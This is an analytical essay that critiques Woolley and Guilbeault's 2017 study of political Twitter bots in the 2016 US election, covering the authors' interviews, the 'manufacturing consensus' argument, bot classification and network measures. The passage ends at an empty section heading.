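# Woolley and Guilbeault's 2017 Study of Political Bots in the 2016 US Election

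## The study and its argument

Samuel Woolley and Douglas Guilbeault's *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America: Manufacturing Consensus Online* (2017) is a working paper about political bots in the 2016 US presidential election. A political bot is a software-run social media account that passes for a real person to influence public opinion. Woolley and Guilbeault combined months of fieldwork around the campaigns with an analysis of about 17 million messages from Twitter (now X). By "manufacturing consensus online", they mean creating the illusion of wide online support for a candidate or idea to win real support for it.

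The paper argues throughout that bots reached well-connected positions on Twitter, where many people could see and pass on their posts, and that this changed what people thought or did. Woolley and Guilbeault have measurements of the bots' positions, but they have much less evidence of an effect on people: some counts of humans retweeting bots, a theory, and the opinions of their interviewees.

### The authors and the project

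In 2017 Woolley was director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute's Computational Propaganda Project and was finishing a doctorate at the University of Washington. Guilbeault, an affiliate of the project, was a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, where he studied social bots and ran online experiments. The European Research Council funded the project through a grant to Philip Howard, its principal investigator. The Ford Foundation also supported it, as did Jigsaw, Google's think-tank, where Woolley held a fellowship.

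The paper is one of nine country studies; the others cover Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, Poland, Russia, Taiwan and Ukraine. Woolley and Howard (2017) summarized the set in *Computational Propaganda Worldwide*. For the nine studies, 12 researchers interviewed 65 experts and analyzed tens of millions of posts on seven platforms. Every team began by asking whether computational propaganda was present in its country, what forms it took, and how it affected public life. The answers varied widely. Bots played a marginal role in German elections, while highly automated accounts produced about 45 percent of Twitter activity in Russia.

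The project released the American study on 19 June 2017. According to Oxford's archive record, it was peer reviewed, although Woolley edited the series with Howard. A version of the paper became chapter 8 of Woolley and Howard's *Computational Propaganda* (Oxford University Press, 2018). The abstract of that chapter, Woolley and Guilbeault's *United States* (2018), has "over 4 million tweets", while the working paper has over 17 million. Much of the fieldwork half also reappears, often word for word, in Woolley's dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus* (2018), which best shows what he meant by that phrase. He later reused the title for a book for general readers, and Park (2026), reviewing that book, still treats manufactured consensus as its core concept.

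### Twitter, bots and propaganda

Twitter users in 2016 posted short messages called tweets and followed other accounts, whose tweets then appeared in their feeds. They could "like" a tweet to show approval, or retweet it to pass it on to their own followers. A hashtag was a word or phrase after a # sign, such as #MAGA for Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", that let people find other tweets on the same subject. Twitter also listed "trends", subjects that its software had identified as popular at the time. Profiles and tweets showed public counts of followers, likes and retweets, and most of the argument is about these counts.

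Woolley explains that Twitter let outside programmers connect their own software to its servers through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests and getting data back. A program could post, like, retweet and reply around the clock without a person at a keyboard, and one person could run many accounts at once. People who could not code used free services such as If This Then That, which carry out simple conditional rules. Facebook gave programmers less access and required real names, so it was harder to maintain large numbers of bots there.

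Woolley and Guilbeault define political bots as automated programs on social media, "written to mimic real people in order to manipulate public opinion". A newspaper account that openly posts headlines automatically is a bot but not a political bot, because it doesn't pose as a person and isn't run to manipulate opinion. The definition is clear but hard to apply, since an outsider can see how often an account posts but has to guess at the motive behind it. A botnet is a group of connected bots.

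The project defined computational propaganda in two ways. The American paper defines it as "the assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" used to influence public opinion. In their summary of the nine studies, Woolley and Howard define it as the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to deliberately distribute misleading information. The introduction to *Computational Propaganda* keeps both, using the first as a technical description and the second to describe a way of communicating. The two definitions cover slightly different cases. If a thousand bots retweet a candidate's accurate statement, that easily fits the technical definition. It fits the other only if the retweet count is itself the misleading information, which is more or less the assumption behind the argument about consensus.

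### How bots are supposed to manufacture consensus

The process starts when someone sets a large number of accounts to follow a candidate and to like and retweet his posts. Woolley and Guilbeault say they observed this. They talked to people who built such accounts, saved screenshots of some of the accounts, and examined a list of nearly 500 suspected bots that a Republican strategist had published.

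Bot activity raises a candidate's counts, but how much it did so for any one candidate is less clear. Woolley cites audits that estimated about half of Donald Trump's Twitter followers were fake, and also reports that Hillary Clinton had a similarly high number of bot followers. If both are right, fake followers inflated both candidates' counts, and any particular advantage for Trump would have to come from something else, such as retweets and hashtags.

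Higher counts make the candidate look more widely supported than he is. In an interview with Woolley, a data scientist who had built political bots compared them to the old trick of planting supporters in a crowd, except that instead of 50 people cheering for an unpopular policy, there are 5,000 bots applauding everything the candidate does. The comparison is good, but people in a hall cannot help hearing the cheers, whereas a Twitter user has to notice a number and take it at face value. Woolley and Guilbeault state this effect as fact, but they did not survey Twitter users to find out what they made of the counts.

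Woolley and Guilbeault then turn to the press, drawing on agenda setting, the theory that the more the media cover a subject, the more important the public thinks it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw set out the theory in 1972 after studying the 1968 presidential campaign, where they found a very strong relationship between the issues the media emphasized and the issues voters judged important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had expressed the idea in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails at telling people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about.

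Woolley and Guilbeault argue that in 2016 Trump largely decided what the media covered, a role usually attributed to editors. In their account, he said so many unexpected things so quickly that reporters could not ignore him, and his supporters and bots kept his words circulating on Twitter. They quote a Harvard report that he got 15 percent more news coverage than Clinton. They also cite a media-tracking firm's estimate that he received nearly five billion dollars' worth of free attention against her "three million". The figure for Clinton must be a slip for three billion, since a gap of more than a thousandfold is inconsistent with a 15 percent lead in coverage.

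In the dissertation, Woolley extends this into a loop he calls a "reification cycle". Bots boosted material about Trump. Trump and his allies used Twitter as their main channel to voters and pointed to his numbers as proof of a following that the polls had missed. News outlets then reported the numbers as a sign of his popularity. Some bot builders targeted the press more directly by having botnets repeat a hashtag until it trended, hoping reporters would write about it. Either way, the candidate looks important as well as popular, and he can look important even to people who dislike him. Woolley accordingly widens the concept in 2018, so that both the bots and the journalists who repeat their numbers manufacture consensus.

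The loop is plausible and partly documented. Trump boasted about his following, and reporters wrote about it. But two of Woolley's main examples, a CNN story about Trump's 20 million followers and a Fox News interview in which Trump credited Twitter with his victory, date from January and March 2017, after the vote. The CNN reporter also warned readers that some of the followers were bots or dormant accounts. Neither work separates the coverage Trump got because of inflated counts from the coverage he would have got anyway, which was presumably most of it for a candidate like Trump.

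The last step in the argument is the bandwagon effect, the tendency to support something because others appear to support it. This step would turn fake support into real support, but Woolley and Guilbeault offer the least evidence for it. They write that the appearance of popularity "theoretically has the effect of galvanizing political support". In the next sentence they drop "theoretically" and write that the illusion of support "can spur actual support through a bandwagon effect". They cite no research on bandwagon effects. When Woolley reworked the passage for his dissertation, he made it a statement about motives, writing that people create the illusion "with the intention of" starting a bandwagon. That claim is safer, and his interviews support it. He also says that the dissertation makes no causal inferences, yet elsewhere in it he writes that the popularity that bots lent to Trump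 "undoubtedly had effect throughout his campaign".

### Consensus and consent

The phrase "manufacturing consensus" is a play on *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book about the American news media. Woolley summarizes the book as an account of how mass media are complicit in controlling public opinion, or even take part in it. He studies how bots are used to make it seem that the public already agrees.

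Herman and Chomsky argue that the news misleads people about the world, whereas Woolley argues that bots mislead people about what others believe. The press has a smaller and more innocent part in his account, since a reporter who cites a retweet count may be as deceived as the reader. Chomsky seems not to have minded the borrowing. In an endorsement of Woolley's later book, reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's, he calls manufacturing consensus an "outgrowth" that has become a science.

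### Democratized propaganda

Woolley and Guilbeault's other main idea is that bots democratize propaganda. Spreading political messages on a large scale used to be the work of governments, parties and broadcasters. On Twitter, anyone who could code a little, or had friends with the software, could set up a propaganda network. To explain the appeal, one bot builder compared automating one profile to tweet every minute with automating a thousand. Woolley and Guilbeault call the result a megaphone effect, in which volume and repetition drown out other messages.

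This fits well with the argument about consensus in one respect, because a false majority needs no central organizer. Enthusiasts who have never met can each add some accounts, and the counts will rise just as they would if a campaign had paid for the accounts. Bots praising a candidate are therefore poor evidence that his campaign put them there.

"Democratize" suggests that power is spreading out, but Woolley and Guilbeault concede that so far people had used bots mainly to push extreme views in support of dominant candidates. Many people could use bots, but access was unequal because skills and money still mattered, and a campaign could afford far more accounts than most hobbyists could run. The word is best read as describing who can make propaganda, not as a claim that the result is good for democracy. In a 2023 Democracy Paradox interview, *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence,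 and Digital Propaganda*, Woolley said that he used the phrase "in a bit of a tongue in cheek way".

Woolley and Guilbeault go further than their evidence on how much of the bot traffic came from ordinary citizens. In the working paper, they write that citizen-built bots "probably accounted for the largest spread of propaganda" in the election. The dissertation omits "probably". Neither text includes a count of bots by owner, and the working paper ends with the admission that nobody knows exactly who was responsible, whether Russian hackers, rogue campaigners, everyday citizens or some mixture.

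### The question they chose to test

Several campaign workers told Woolley that bots were a waste of money, because retweets do not win votes. Woolley and Guilbeault call it a "straw-man argument" to dismiss digital tactics just because no one can draw a direct line from social media activity to votes. Too many other people and pressures influence how someone votes for anyone to trace that link. They therefore asked whether bots have the capacity to influence the flow of political information over social media, a question they thought they could answer.

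Woolley and Guilbeault thought bots' influence on political discussion mattered even apart from any effect on votes. By their figures, more than 60 percent of Americans relied on social media for political discussion, and whatever shapes that discussion may contribute "downstream" to many kinds of political behavior, including voting. Earlier experiments had shown that purpose-built bots could score well on commercial measures of influence and seed the spread of misinformation on Twitter. Other researchers had estimated how much of the election talk came from bots. According to Woolley and Guilbeault, none of these researchers had examined in detail how much influence bots gained within the network during a particular political event.

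The choice of "capacity" is reasonable, but the word is ambiguous. A map of who retweets whom can show that an account is central enough to spread a message widely, but not whether the message changed anyone's mind. In the working paper's abstract, Woolley and Guilbeault report that bots reached "positions of measurable influence", conclude from this that they "did affect the flow of information", and then claim that bots can influence political processes of global significance. The abstract of the 2018 chapter includes only the finding about positions. In the body of the working paper, they leave the effects on "actual on-the-ground political behaviour" to future studies.

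## What campaign staff and bot builders said

The first half of the working paper is based on fieldwork Woolley did between February 2016 and the weeks after the November election. He wanted to find out who was making political bots and what they hoped to achieve with them. Interviews, though good for answering these questions, are poorly suited to measuring how many bots there were or whether they worked.

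### The fieldwork

Woolley and Guilbeault call their method "deep hanging out", a phrase from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Woolley knocked on doors in New York for Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination, and made calls and sent texts for Clinton in Detroit. Staff at Trump's headquarters turned him away twice, so he corresponded with people who worked for the campaign and talked to supporters at rallies. He also went to a thinly attended meeting at a Manhattan technology store, where Cambridge Analytica, then little known, explained the data analysis it was doing for Ted Cruz, the Texas senator running against Trump for the Republican nomination. The firm later worked for Trump and drew sensational press coverage for its claims about psychological targeting.

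Online, Woolley followed the candidates, became familiar with the accounts that regularly retweeted them, and took screenshots of those that looked automated. Bots were often short-lived because their owners took them down after a job or Twitter deleted them, so the screenshots may be the only remaining record of some.

The working paper does not give the number of interviews. In his dissertation, which draws on the same fieldwork, Woolley reports over 40 and gives all his informants pseudonyms. It is unclear who they were. In the abstract he divides them among campaigns, journalists and "digital constituents", his term for politically active citizens with no tie to a campaign or news organization. In the methods chapter he writes that they all built bots, which seems inconsistent with the party officials he quotes. The working paper dates his key conversation with a Trump strategist to November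 2016, but the dissertation dates it to 16 September. The difference matters somewhat because anyone explaining Trump's success after the election had the benefit of hindsight.

In a March 2018 interview for a PBS Frontline documentary, Sam Woolley said that it took months to reach the first bot builders, who then led him to others. This is a sensible way to find people who would rather stay hidden, but it tends to produce a group of people who know one another, and such a group can't be used to estimate how common bot building was in the country.

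### Testimony from inside the campaigns

The Trump strategist, whom Woolley calls Cassidy, did contract work for the campaign. He gave Woolley the idea that Trump had reversed the usual process of agenda setting. Cassidy said the strategy was "to keep things moving so fast, to talk so loudly" that neither the media nor the public could keep up. Clint, a conservative social media expert, said Trump used Twitter as a megaphone. Al, a senior figure in the Republican Party, said the campaigns he had worked on treated online marketing as the "Wild West", where anything goes as long as the candidate gets the most attention.

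Woolley and Guilbeault use these remarks in their account of bots, but none of the three men mentions bots in the quotes. Trump himself was fast and loud, which a candidate can be without any software.

Jane, who worked for the Republican National Committee, is a much more useful witness. When Woolley asked whether she had seen campaigns use bots, she said, "Yes, absolutely," and called it a common tactic in presidential campaigns and "lower down the ladder". She thought bots were a waste of money, but said that digital teams would try anything and that bots were not illegal. Her testimony is credible partly because it did not help her party. Still, Woolley and Guilbeault do not report which campaigns she meant or how many accounts they ran, so the tactic she called common could be anything from buying a few followers to running a large botnet.

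According to Woolley, insiders said emphatically that earlier campaigns they had worked on had used bots, but they were less forthcoming about whether Trump's or Clinton's 2016 campaign had bought any. Cassidy and two others with inside knowledge, Eastwood and Elmira, suggested that consultants far removed from official staff did any buying. This is possible, since the Federal Election Commission tracks campaign spending but not the details of what goes to subcontractors. Woolley concedes that his informants had no convincing evidence that this happened, but he opens the same chapter by arguing that mainstream campaigns and their subcontractors had used these tools and still did.

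### The accounts that attacked Ted Cruz

The best-documented case from the fieldwork began on 7 April 2016, when Trump and Cruz were still fighting for the nomination. Hundreds of automated Twitter accounts started posting the same message. It told people who still got Cruz's automated campaign calls after opting out that they could complain to the Federal Communications Commission. In two years of studying bots abroad, Woolley had not seen anyone use them to make claims about campaign law.

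Patrick Ruffini, a Republican strategist who had been webmaster of George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, noticed that some of these concerned citizens had no followers. He published a spreadsheet of nearly 500 accounts that he believed were automated. RedState's *If you ever wondered where all those Trump trolls on Twitter* (2016) noted that Ruffini belonged to the "Never Trump" camp of Republicans.

Woolley and Guilbeault report that in one month the accounts sent nearly two million tweets, 400,000 of them about Trump, and retweeted Dan Scavino, Trump's social media director, nearly 15,000 times. The Daily Dot (2016) gives similar figures from Ruffini for the 30 days before 7 April, with just over 1.7 million tweets, about 411,000 of them about Trump, and 13,000 retweets of Scavino. By either count, the average account tweeted well over 100 times a day, and at least three-quarters of the tweets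 were not about Trump.

Much of the rest was marketing. Ruffini found the accounts sharing fashion and beauty news and "17 Marketing Tips for B2B Websites". Woolley and Guilbeault saved screenshots of one that mixed praise for Trump with Russian memes and advertisements for fake followers. Some of the accounts had names like "1000-likes.com". This looks more like a commercial network that someone had hired or borrowed than the "purpose-built" accounts Woolley and Guilbeault describe, since marketing tips would have been of little use in attacking Cruz.

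Nobody established who ran it. Panagiotis Metaxas, a researcher who had studied earlier political bots, told The Daily Dot that a marketing company was probably using provocative subjects to get attention for its advertisements. Woolley guessed at the time that campaigns hired digital strategy firms, which used bots without close involvement from the candidates. Ruffini thought the effort looked professional, but said he did not know whether the campaign was paying for it. The campaign did not answer The Daily Dot's questions. The accounts may not all have been bots. The Daily Dot ran 20 of them, chosen at random, through BotOrNot, a tool that scores how closely a Twitter account resembles known bots, and 12 scored as more likely bots than not.

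An account called @WDFx2EU, which used the name MicroChip, posted the message about Cruz's calls, and many of the other accounts retweeted it. Ruffini said the account had nearly 90,000 followers, although it had not existed on 1 March. BuzzFeed News' *Never Mind The Russians, Meet The Bot King* later described MicroChip as a notorious pro-Trump ringleader and recounted how he deliberately made a subject trend one evening. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *What We Know About 'Microchip,' the FBI’s Far-Right Judas* (2023), he said in court in 2023 that he was a self-employed app developer who had joined Twitter in 2015.

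If MicroChip was acting on his own, his case fits the idea of democratized propaganda fairly well, because one enthusiast with technical skills made himself sound like hundreds of people. But it would still be unclear who owned the accounts that repeated his message, or whether anyone paid for them.

The original tweets disappeared soon after Ruffini drew attention to them, and Twitter suspended several of the accounts. Woolley and Guilbeault do not report whether the regulator received any extra complaints. The following year, Cruz's campaign spokesman, Ron Nehring, said that hostile accounts had flooded his Twitter feed whenever he criticized Trump, according to Roll Call's *Cruz Spokesman Saw Suspicious Twitter Activity in 2016 Campaign* (2017). The April attack was therefore probably not an isolated case, although the origin of the accounts Nehring described was also unclear.

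The tactic was not new. Woolley and Guilbeault cite a botnet that researchers discovered during the 2010 special election for a Massachusetts Senate seat. It spread the allegation that the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley, was anti-Catholic. Her Republican opponent, Scott Brown, won, but his win does not show that the bots helped him. In 2012, Mitt Romney's presidential campaign faced accusations of buying thousands of Twitter followers to make him seem more popular. Woolley and Guilbeault do not say who was responsible in either case.

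### People who built bots on their own

Woolley had planned to study civil society groups alongside campaigns and journalists. He changed his plan after a trip to Detroit in March 2016, where he heard about people who were using political bots but didn't work for a campaign. Students waiting in line for a Clinton rally told him that people they knew were spreading political news with bots. The next day, someone at a Clinton call center mentioned a friend who was using a bot on the dating app Tinder to tell her matches why they should vote for Sanders.

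The builders he later met had various motives. Olaf, a retired software engineer in the Midwest, said he ran several thousand Twitter accounts and hoped that becoming a famous pundit there would get him onto television. Walter built bots to argue with people who disagreed with his politics, which he found cathartic and which saved him from arguing with them himself. Others wanted money. Roger, who worked in technology in New York and built political bots in his spare time, said bots could "plant and boost conversations" for people who earned advertising income from fake news sites.

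Mayer, a computational researcher, said she had tested accounts run partly by software and partly by a person. The accounts started conversations in Facebook groups and left once real users had taken up the subject. She could keep several thousand bots running on Twitter, but was lucky to manage 15 on Facebook.

Woolley also includes Pan, a Chicago educator and software engineer whose bot posted facts about nuclear weapons to more than 50,000 followers. He calls Pan a prime example of a citizen bot maker. But Pan's bot was openly a bot, so it doesn't fit Woolley and Guilbeault's definition of a political bot. The existence of people like Pan shows that many citizens could automate an account, but not that they spread propaganda.

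The strongest evidence comes from a case that Woolley traced himself. In early 2016 he was watching accounts that posted near-identical messages, liked one another's tweets within seconds and linked to the same websites. The sites' registration records led him to a retired software developer on the East Coast. The man declined a formal interview, but said he was just a regular person sharing conservative content. His accounts tweeted every three to five minutes, day and night, and regularly attacked Clinton without backing any other candidate. After their exchange he put his real name on the profiles and announced that he was not a bot. Woolley could check this man's statements against the behavior of his accounts, but he saw only several of the thousands Olaf claimed.

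### Republicans and Democrats

Woolley and Guilbeault write that people from both parties used bots, but that Republicans, from the mainstream to the far-right "alt-right" movement, made "particular use" of them. Jane's testimony is good evidence that Republican campaigns used bots, but the working paper quotes no Democratic insider on whether Democratic campaigns did the same, so the interviews can't establish a difference between the parties. This omission is odd, since Woolley had volunteered for two Democratic candidates and could not get access to the Trump campaign. Democrats may have used fewer bots or been less candid about them.

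Reports from the spring of 2016 show little difference between the parties in automated followers. Fortune's *Are Trump and Clinton Buying Fake Twitter Followers?* (2016) repeated a claim by the technology site TechRepublic that both candidates were especially "aggressive" on social media, but cautioned that many automated accounts have legitimate uses. Woolley told The Daily Dot that Trump and Clinton both had unusually large numbers of bot followers. An analysis for the news site FiveThirtyEight put the automated share at 8 percent for Trump and 7 percent for Clinton, against about 4 percent or less for their primary rivals. These figures are far below those from the audits that found about half of Trump's followers to be fake. In the dissertation, Woolley cites one of those audits as corroborating FiveThirtyEight, without mentioning how much they disagree.

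Tweet data show more bots on Trump's side than on Clinton's, but his supporters were not the same as the Republican Party. In the Cruz case, both the target and the man who exposed the accounts were Republicans. It is safer to conclude that some Republican campaigns used bots and that more bots promoted Trump than Clinton. It is still unclear whether Republicans used bots more than Democrats did.

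### Campaigns, citizens and foreign governments

The claim that citizen-built bots probably spread the most propaganda is a guess without a count of bots by owner, and the testimony suggests that such guesses are unreliable. According to Woolley, most of the citizen builders he met ran 10 or 20 accounts, or perhaps 100 or 200. One person with 2,000 accounts has as many as 100 people with 20 each, so the total depends heavily on a few very large operators. Woolley writes that campaigns and media companies can easily run thousands of accounts, and people at these organizations were the least willing to talk about 2016.

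He also leaves foreign operators out of his chapter on citizens, although elsewhere he cites a 2017 Senate hearing where a senator listed bots among the tools Russia used in the election. He has no estimate for campaigns or for Russia, so he cannot rank citizens above either.

Some of the propaganda did not come from bots in the strict sense. DemTech's *Inside Trump’s ‘cyborg’ Twitter army* (2016), a note on the Oxford project's website, points out that Trump also benefited from human trolls and from "cyborgs", accounts that mix automation with human input. Woolley has good grounds for saying that independent builders existed, because he repeatedly tried to link the builders he found to campaigns or other organized efforts and often found no connection.

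### Whether the bots worked

Woolley and Guilbeault's straw-man reply to campaign workers who doubted bots does not quite address Jane's point. She had seen campaigns use bots and thought they could have spent the money better, but she was not asking anyone to link bots to votes. Woolley and Guilbeault add that some researchers had tried to find such a link, but the two studies they cite measured bot activity on Twitter, not how anyone voted.

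Woolley and Guilbeault also complain that companies and campaigners "conveniently undersell" the effects of bots. Some may, but people who build bots or sell them to campaigns have good reason to exaggerate those effects, and Woolley and Guilbeault are less suspicious of them. Woolley told Frontline about another party insider, who said that campaigns had used bots since 2010 and called it a "nonissue". Woolley answered that, according to research he did not name, real people quickly gravitate to those who look popular online. But in the introduction to the working paper, he and Guilbeault write that strategists and supporters who used bots to change people's views often did not know whether the bots had any effect on what people read.

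## The network analysis of election tweets

The interviews could not settle this, so Woolley and Guilbeault turned to Twitter data. They collected election tweets, sorted accounts into bots and humans, mapped who retweeted whom, and measured how central the bots were in that network. Their published totals allow simple arithmetic checks that they did not make, and several of the figures fail those checks.

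### The tweets

Woolley and Guilbeault collected about 17 million tweets from 1,798,127 users between 1 and 11 November 2016, ending three days after the election. They used Twitter's streaming API, which supplies tweets as people post them, up to about 1 percent of everything on the platform. They requested tweets with particular hashtags, and the list they printed in *Computational Propaganda* has 20 associated with Clinton, 20 with Trump, and seven that are neutral. Hashtags are a rough way to sort opinion, since #Trump counts for Trump even when a critic uses it.

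In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) tracked what appear to be the same 47 hashtags from 1 to 9 November and collected 19.4 million tweets from 3.7 million users. Woolley and Guilbeault's collection ran two days longer but has fewer tweets and about half the users, and they do not explain why. Neither total is a full count of tweets about the election, because Twitter did not disclose exactly how it sampled and Kollanyi and colleagues hit its cap on election day.

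### Sorting bots from humans

Woolley and Guilbeault sent each account's profile and 200 most recent tweets to BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) explain in *BotOrNot* that the tool calculates more than 1,000 features of an account, covering its profile, contacts, timing, language, emotional tone and place in networks of retweets and mentions. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then compares the account with about 15,000 known bots and 16,000 humans and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Woolley and Guilbeault classed any account that scored above 0.5 as a bot.

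Woolley and Guilbeault obtained scores for 157,504 accounts and classed 15,805 of them, or 10 percent, as bots. That left 91 percent of users without a score. They say that these users had deleted their accounts or did not have public profiles, but this can't be the main reason. When they repeated the exercise for the 2018 chapter, only 3 percent of accounts had disappeared and 2 percent were private.

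A more likely explanation is the service's rate limit, which Davis and colleagues give as 180 requests every 15 minutes. Even at one request per account, a single user would have needed 104 days to score every account, but only about nine to score 157,504. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain how Woolley and Guilbeault chose the accounts they scored. If they began with the busiest ones, the 10 percent figure is weak evidence about the rest.

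Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social Bots Distort the 2016 US Presidential Election Online Discussion*, used the same tool and cut-off on tweets from September and October. They also couldn't score every account, but they explained their choice to score the 50,000 most active, which had produced about 60 percent of the tweets. They extrapolated from these to about 400,000 bots, or 15 percent of all users, which assumes that bots were as common among less active accounts as among the most active. Kollanyi and colleagues used no classifier and flagged any account that tweeted at least 50 times a day on the election hashtags.

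| | Woolley and Guilbeault | Bessi and Ferrara | Kollanyi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2016 | 1–11 November | 16 September–21 October, with gaps | 1–9 November |
| Tweets | About 17 million | 20.7 million | 19.4 million |
| Users | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 3.7 million |
| Accounts tested | 157,504 | 50,000 | All |
| Accounts flagged | 15,805 | 7,183 | 4,160 |

The last two studies measure different things, although their figures for bot traffic are similar, at 19 and 18 percent of tweets. The first figure comes from an estimated 400,000 accounts and the second from 4,160, some of which probably belonged to very active human users.

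### Three measures of position

A network of six accounts can show how the measures work. Suppose A, B and C have all retweeted one another. C and D have also retweeted each other, as have D and E, and D and F. Each of these six pairs counts as a link.

The k-core is the part of a network left after repeatedly removing every account with fewer than k links to the accounts that remain. In this network, finding the 2-core starts with removing E and F, which have one link each. D then has only its link to C, so it is removed too. A, B and C still have two links each, and they form the 2-core. D started with more links than A or B, but two of its three links were to E and F, which had no other links.

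Betweenness centrality counts how many shortest paths between other accounts pass through a given account. D is on the shortest path between seven of the ten pairs of other accounts, C is on six, and the other four accounts are on none. D therefore has the highest betweenness in the network, even though it is outside the 2-core.

Transitivity is the share of connected triples in a whole group that close into triangles, where a connected triple is an account and two of its neighbors. This network has eight connected triples, with one centered on A, one on B, three on C and three on D. Only the three within the triangle of A, B and C are closed, so transitivity is 3/8, or 0.375.

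### Bots in the core

For the k-core analysis, Woolley and Guilbeault linked two accounts only if each had retweeted the other. They kept the largest connected component, the largest group in which a chain of links connects every two accounts. It had 38,306 accounts and 102,623 links, and 3,517 of the accounts, about 9 percent, were bots according to BotOrNot's scores. Nearly a third of these bots were in cores of 10 or higher. Woolley and Guilbeault conclude that bots "infiltrated the core discussion network". They cite research on online protests, where people at the core could start chains of recruitment.

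Woolley and Guilbeault don't report the share of humans in the same cores. If it was also a third, the bots were no more central than the humans. They plot the humans next to the bots, but the only figure they give for humans is that half were in the outermost layer. Their total of 34,922 humans is also slightly off, since adding the bots gives 133 more accounts than the network had.

The near match shows that Woolley and Guilbeault left unscored accounts, and all their retweets, off the map. Restoring those accounts could move bots and humans into higher cores but not lower ones, so both may have been deeper in the real network than they appear.

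Bots can also get into a high core by retweeting one another. Eleven bots that all retweet each other form a 10-core without any humans. This may have happened on a large scale. The core contained more than 1,100 bots (a third of 3,517), but when Woolley and Guilbeault later looked for bots that humans had retweeted, they found only 695. Unless that search missed many small, separate clusters, hundreds of the bots in the core had mutual links only with other bots.

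Woolley and Guilbeault presented their detailed look at bots' network influence as new, but Bessi and Ferrara had already run a k-core analysis of election retweets. Bessi and Ferrara asked the more useful question of what share of each core was bots. That share rose from roughly 3 percent to above 12 percent as k went from 10 to 100. But the human share also rose, because BotOrNot had labeled more of the accounts near the center. Bots made up 15 percent of the accounts with a clear label, so 12 percent does not show that they were unusually common in the core.

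### Bots between other accounts

Woolley and Guilbeault measured betweenness using one-way links, each running from an account to the account it had retweeted. They found that 204 bots had above-average betweenness, 487 were retweeted by an above-average number of accounts, and 800 had retweeted an above-average number of accounts.

"Above average" is not very informative here because a few accounts usually hold most of the betweenness in a retweet network and pull the average far above the typical account. In the six-account example, C and D have all 13 paths and the other four accounts have none. Woolley and Guilbeault do not report how many humans were above average, so readers cannot tell whether bots did better or worse than people. The 204 above-average bots were only 1.3 percent of all the bots they identified, or 6 percent of those in the mutual-retweet network.

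González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, found that bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts but were much less visible than verified ones. The comparison matters because an average over all users would hide that difference.

Treating betweenness as control over information is also a stretch. If a message can't take the shortest path, it can often take a slightly longer one. And a path on the map may not be a route that any message took. If someone retweeted a bot's joke and the bot retweeted a stranger's poll, the map has a path from that person to the stranger through the bot, even if no single message traveled along it.

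Woolley and Guilbeault's test of centrality was not fully independent of their test for bots, either. Davis and colleagues list centrality measures among BotOrNot's features, and the longer list of 1,150 features in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) includes network density. An account's network position may therefore have made the tool more or less likely to label it a bot. The overlap is only partial, because BotOrNot uses an account's recent activity rather than the election network, but its effect on the results is unknown.

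### Humans who retweeted bots

Woolley and Guilbeault then mapped only the cases in which a human had retweeted a bot. This network had 15,904 humans and 695 bots, or 11 percent of the humans and 4 percent of the bots they had scored. These humans retweeted none of the other 96 percent of bots, except possibly some in small clusters outside the main network.

Woolley and Guilbeault report that about two people on average retweeted each bot, which cannot be right. Each of the 15,904 humans in the network retweeted at least one of the 695 bots, so the average must be at least 15,904 divided by 695, or about 23.

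The same mistake seems to recur in *Computational Propaganda*. Woolley and Guilbeault report 81,935 people, 1,572 bots and an average of 2.3 people per bot, but also that 483 of the bots were retweeted by an average of 378 people each. Those 483 bots account for more than 182,000 links, so the average for all the bots must be at least 116. Dividing the links by the total number of people and bots gives 2.2 or 2.3. Woolley and Guilbeault probably divided by this total instead of the number of bots. The error weakens their case because it makes bots look less popular than they were.

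The working paper's figures for the most retweeted bots are also inconsistent. It reports that humans retweeted 122 bots more than once, and that these bots averaged 63 retweets from 40 people. That makes 4,880 links between people and bots. The remaining 573 bots could add only one link each, for a total of 5,453, which leaves over 10,000 of the 15,904 humans without a link to any bot. The title of the accompanying diagram mentions removing all users with only one connection. If Woolley and Guilbeault had removed everyone who retweeted just one bot before calculating these averages, that would explain the gap, but the bots would then have had far more than 40 human retweeters each on average.

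### The Trump and Clinton botnets

Woolley and Guilbeault also compared the two candidates' botnets. They took the tweets with each candidate's hashtags, kept only mutual retweets between bots, and called the largest connected group a botnet, though the method did not test whether its accounts had a single owner. The largest Trump botnet had 944 accounts and the largest Clinton botnet had 264, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

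Much of this gap probably reflects the greater volume of tweets on Trump's side. Kollanyi and colleagues counted 10.4 million tweets with only pro-Trump hashtags and 3.6 million with only pro-Clinton ones, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. But highly automated accounts also produced a larger share of the pro-Trump tweets, 23 percent compared with 14 percent of the pro-Clinton ones. Bessi and Ferrara found a smaller difference among users whose hashtags clearly favored one candidate, with bots making up 11 percent of Trump's supporters and 8 percent of Clinton's. All three studies found more automation on Trump's side, so it is fairly safe to say that more bots promoted Trump.

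The claim that Trump's bots were better organized is much weaker. Transitivity, the share of connected triples that close into triangles, was only about one in a hundred in both botnets. It was 0.01 in the Trump botnet and 0.009 in the Clinton botnet, a difference that could be due to rounding.

Woolley and Guilbeault compared each botnet with 1,000 random networks that had the same number of accounts and links. The random versions of the Trump botnet had an average score of 0.004, well below the real botnet's score. More than half of the random versions of the Clinton botnet scored above the real one. They conclude that the organization among Clinton's bots may have been accidental, but that this was far less likely for Trump's.

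This comparison put the Clinton botnet at a disadvantage because it was smaller. The expected transitivity of a random network is roughly the chance that any two accounts are linked. Connecting the Clinton botnet's 264 accounts takes at least 263 links, which makes that chance at least about 0.008. For the Trump botnet's 944 accounts, the minimum is 0.002. Random networks of this kind also lack very popular accounts, which can create triangles in real retweet networks without coordination. A fairer comparison would have kept each account's number of links and shuffled whom it linked to. These scores are not good evidence that Trump's bots were better organized, though they may have been.

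### The 2018 revision

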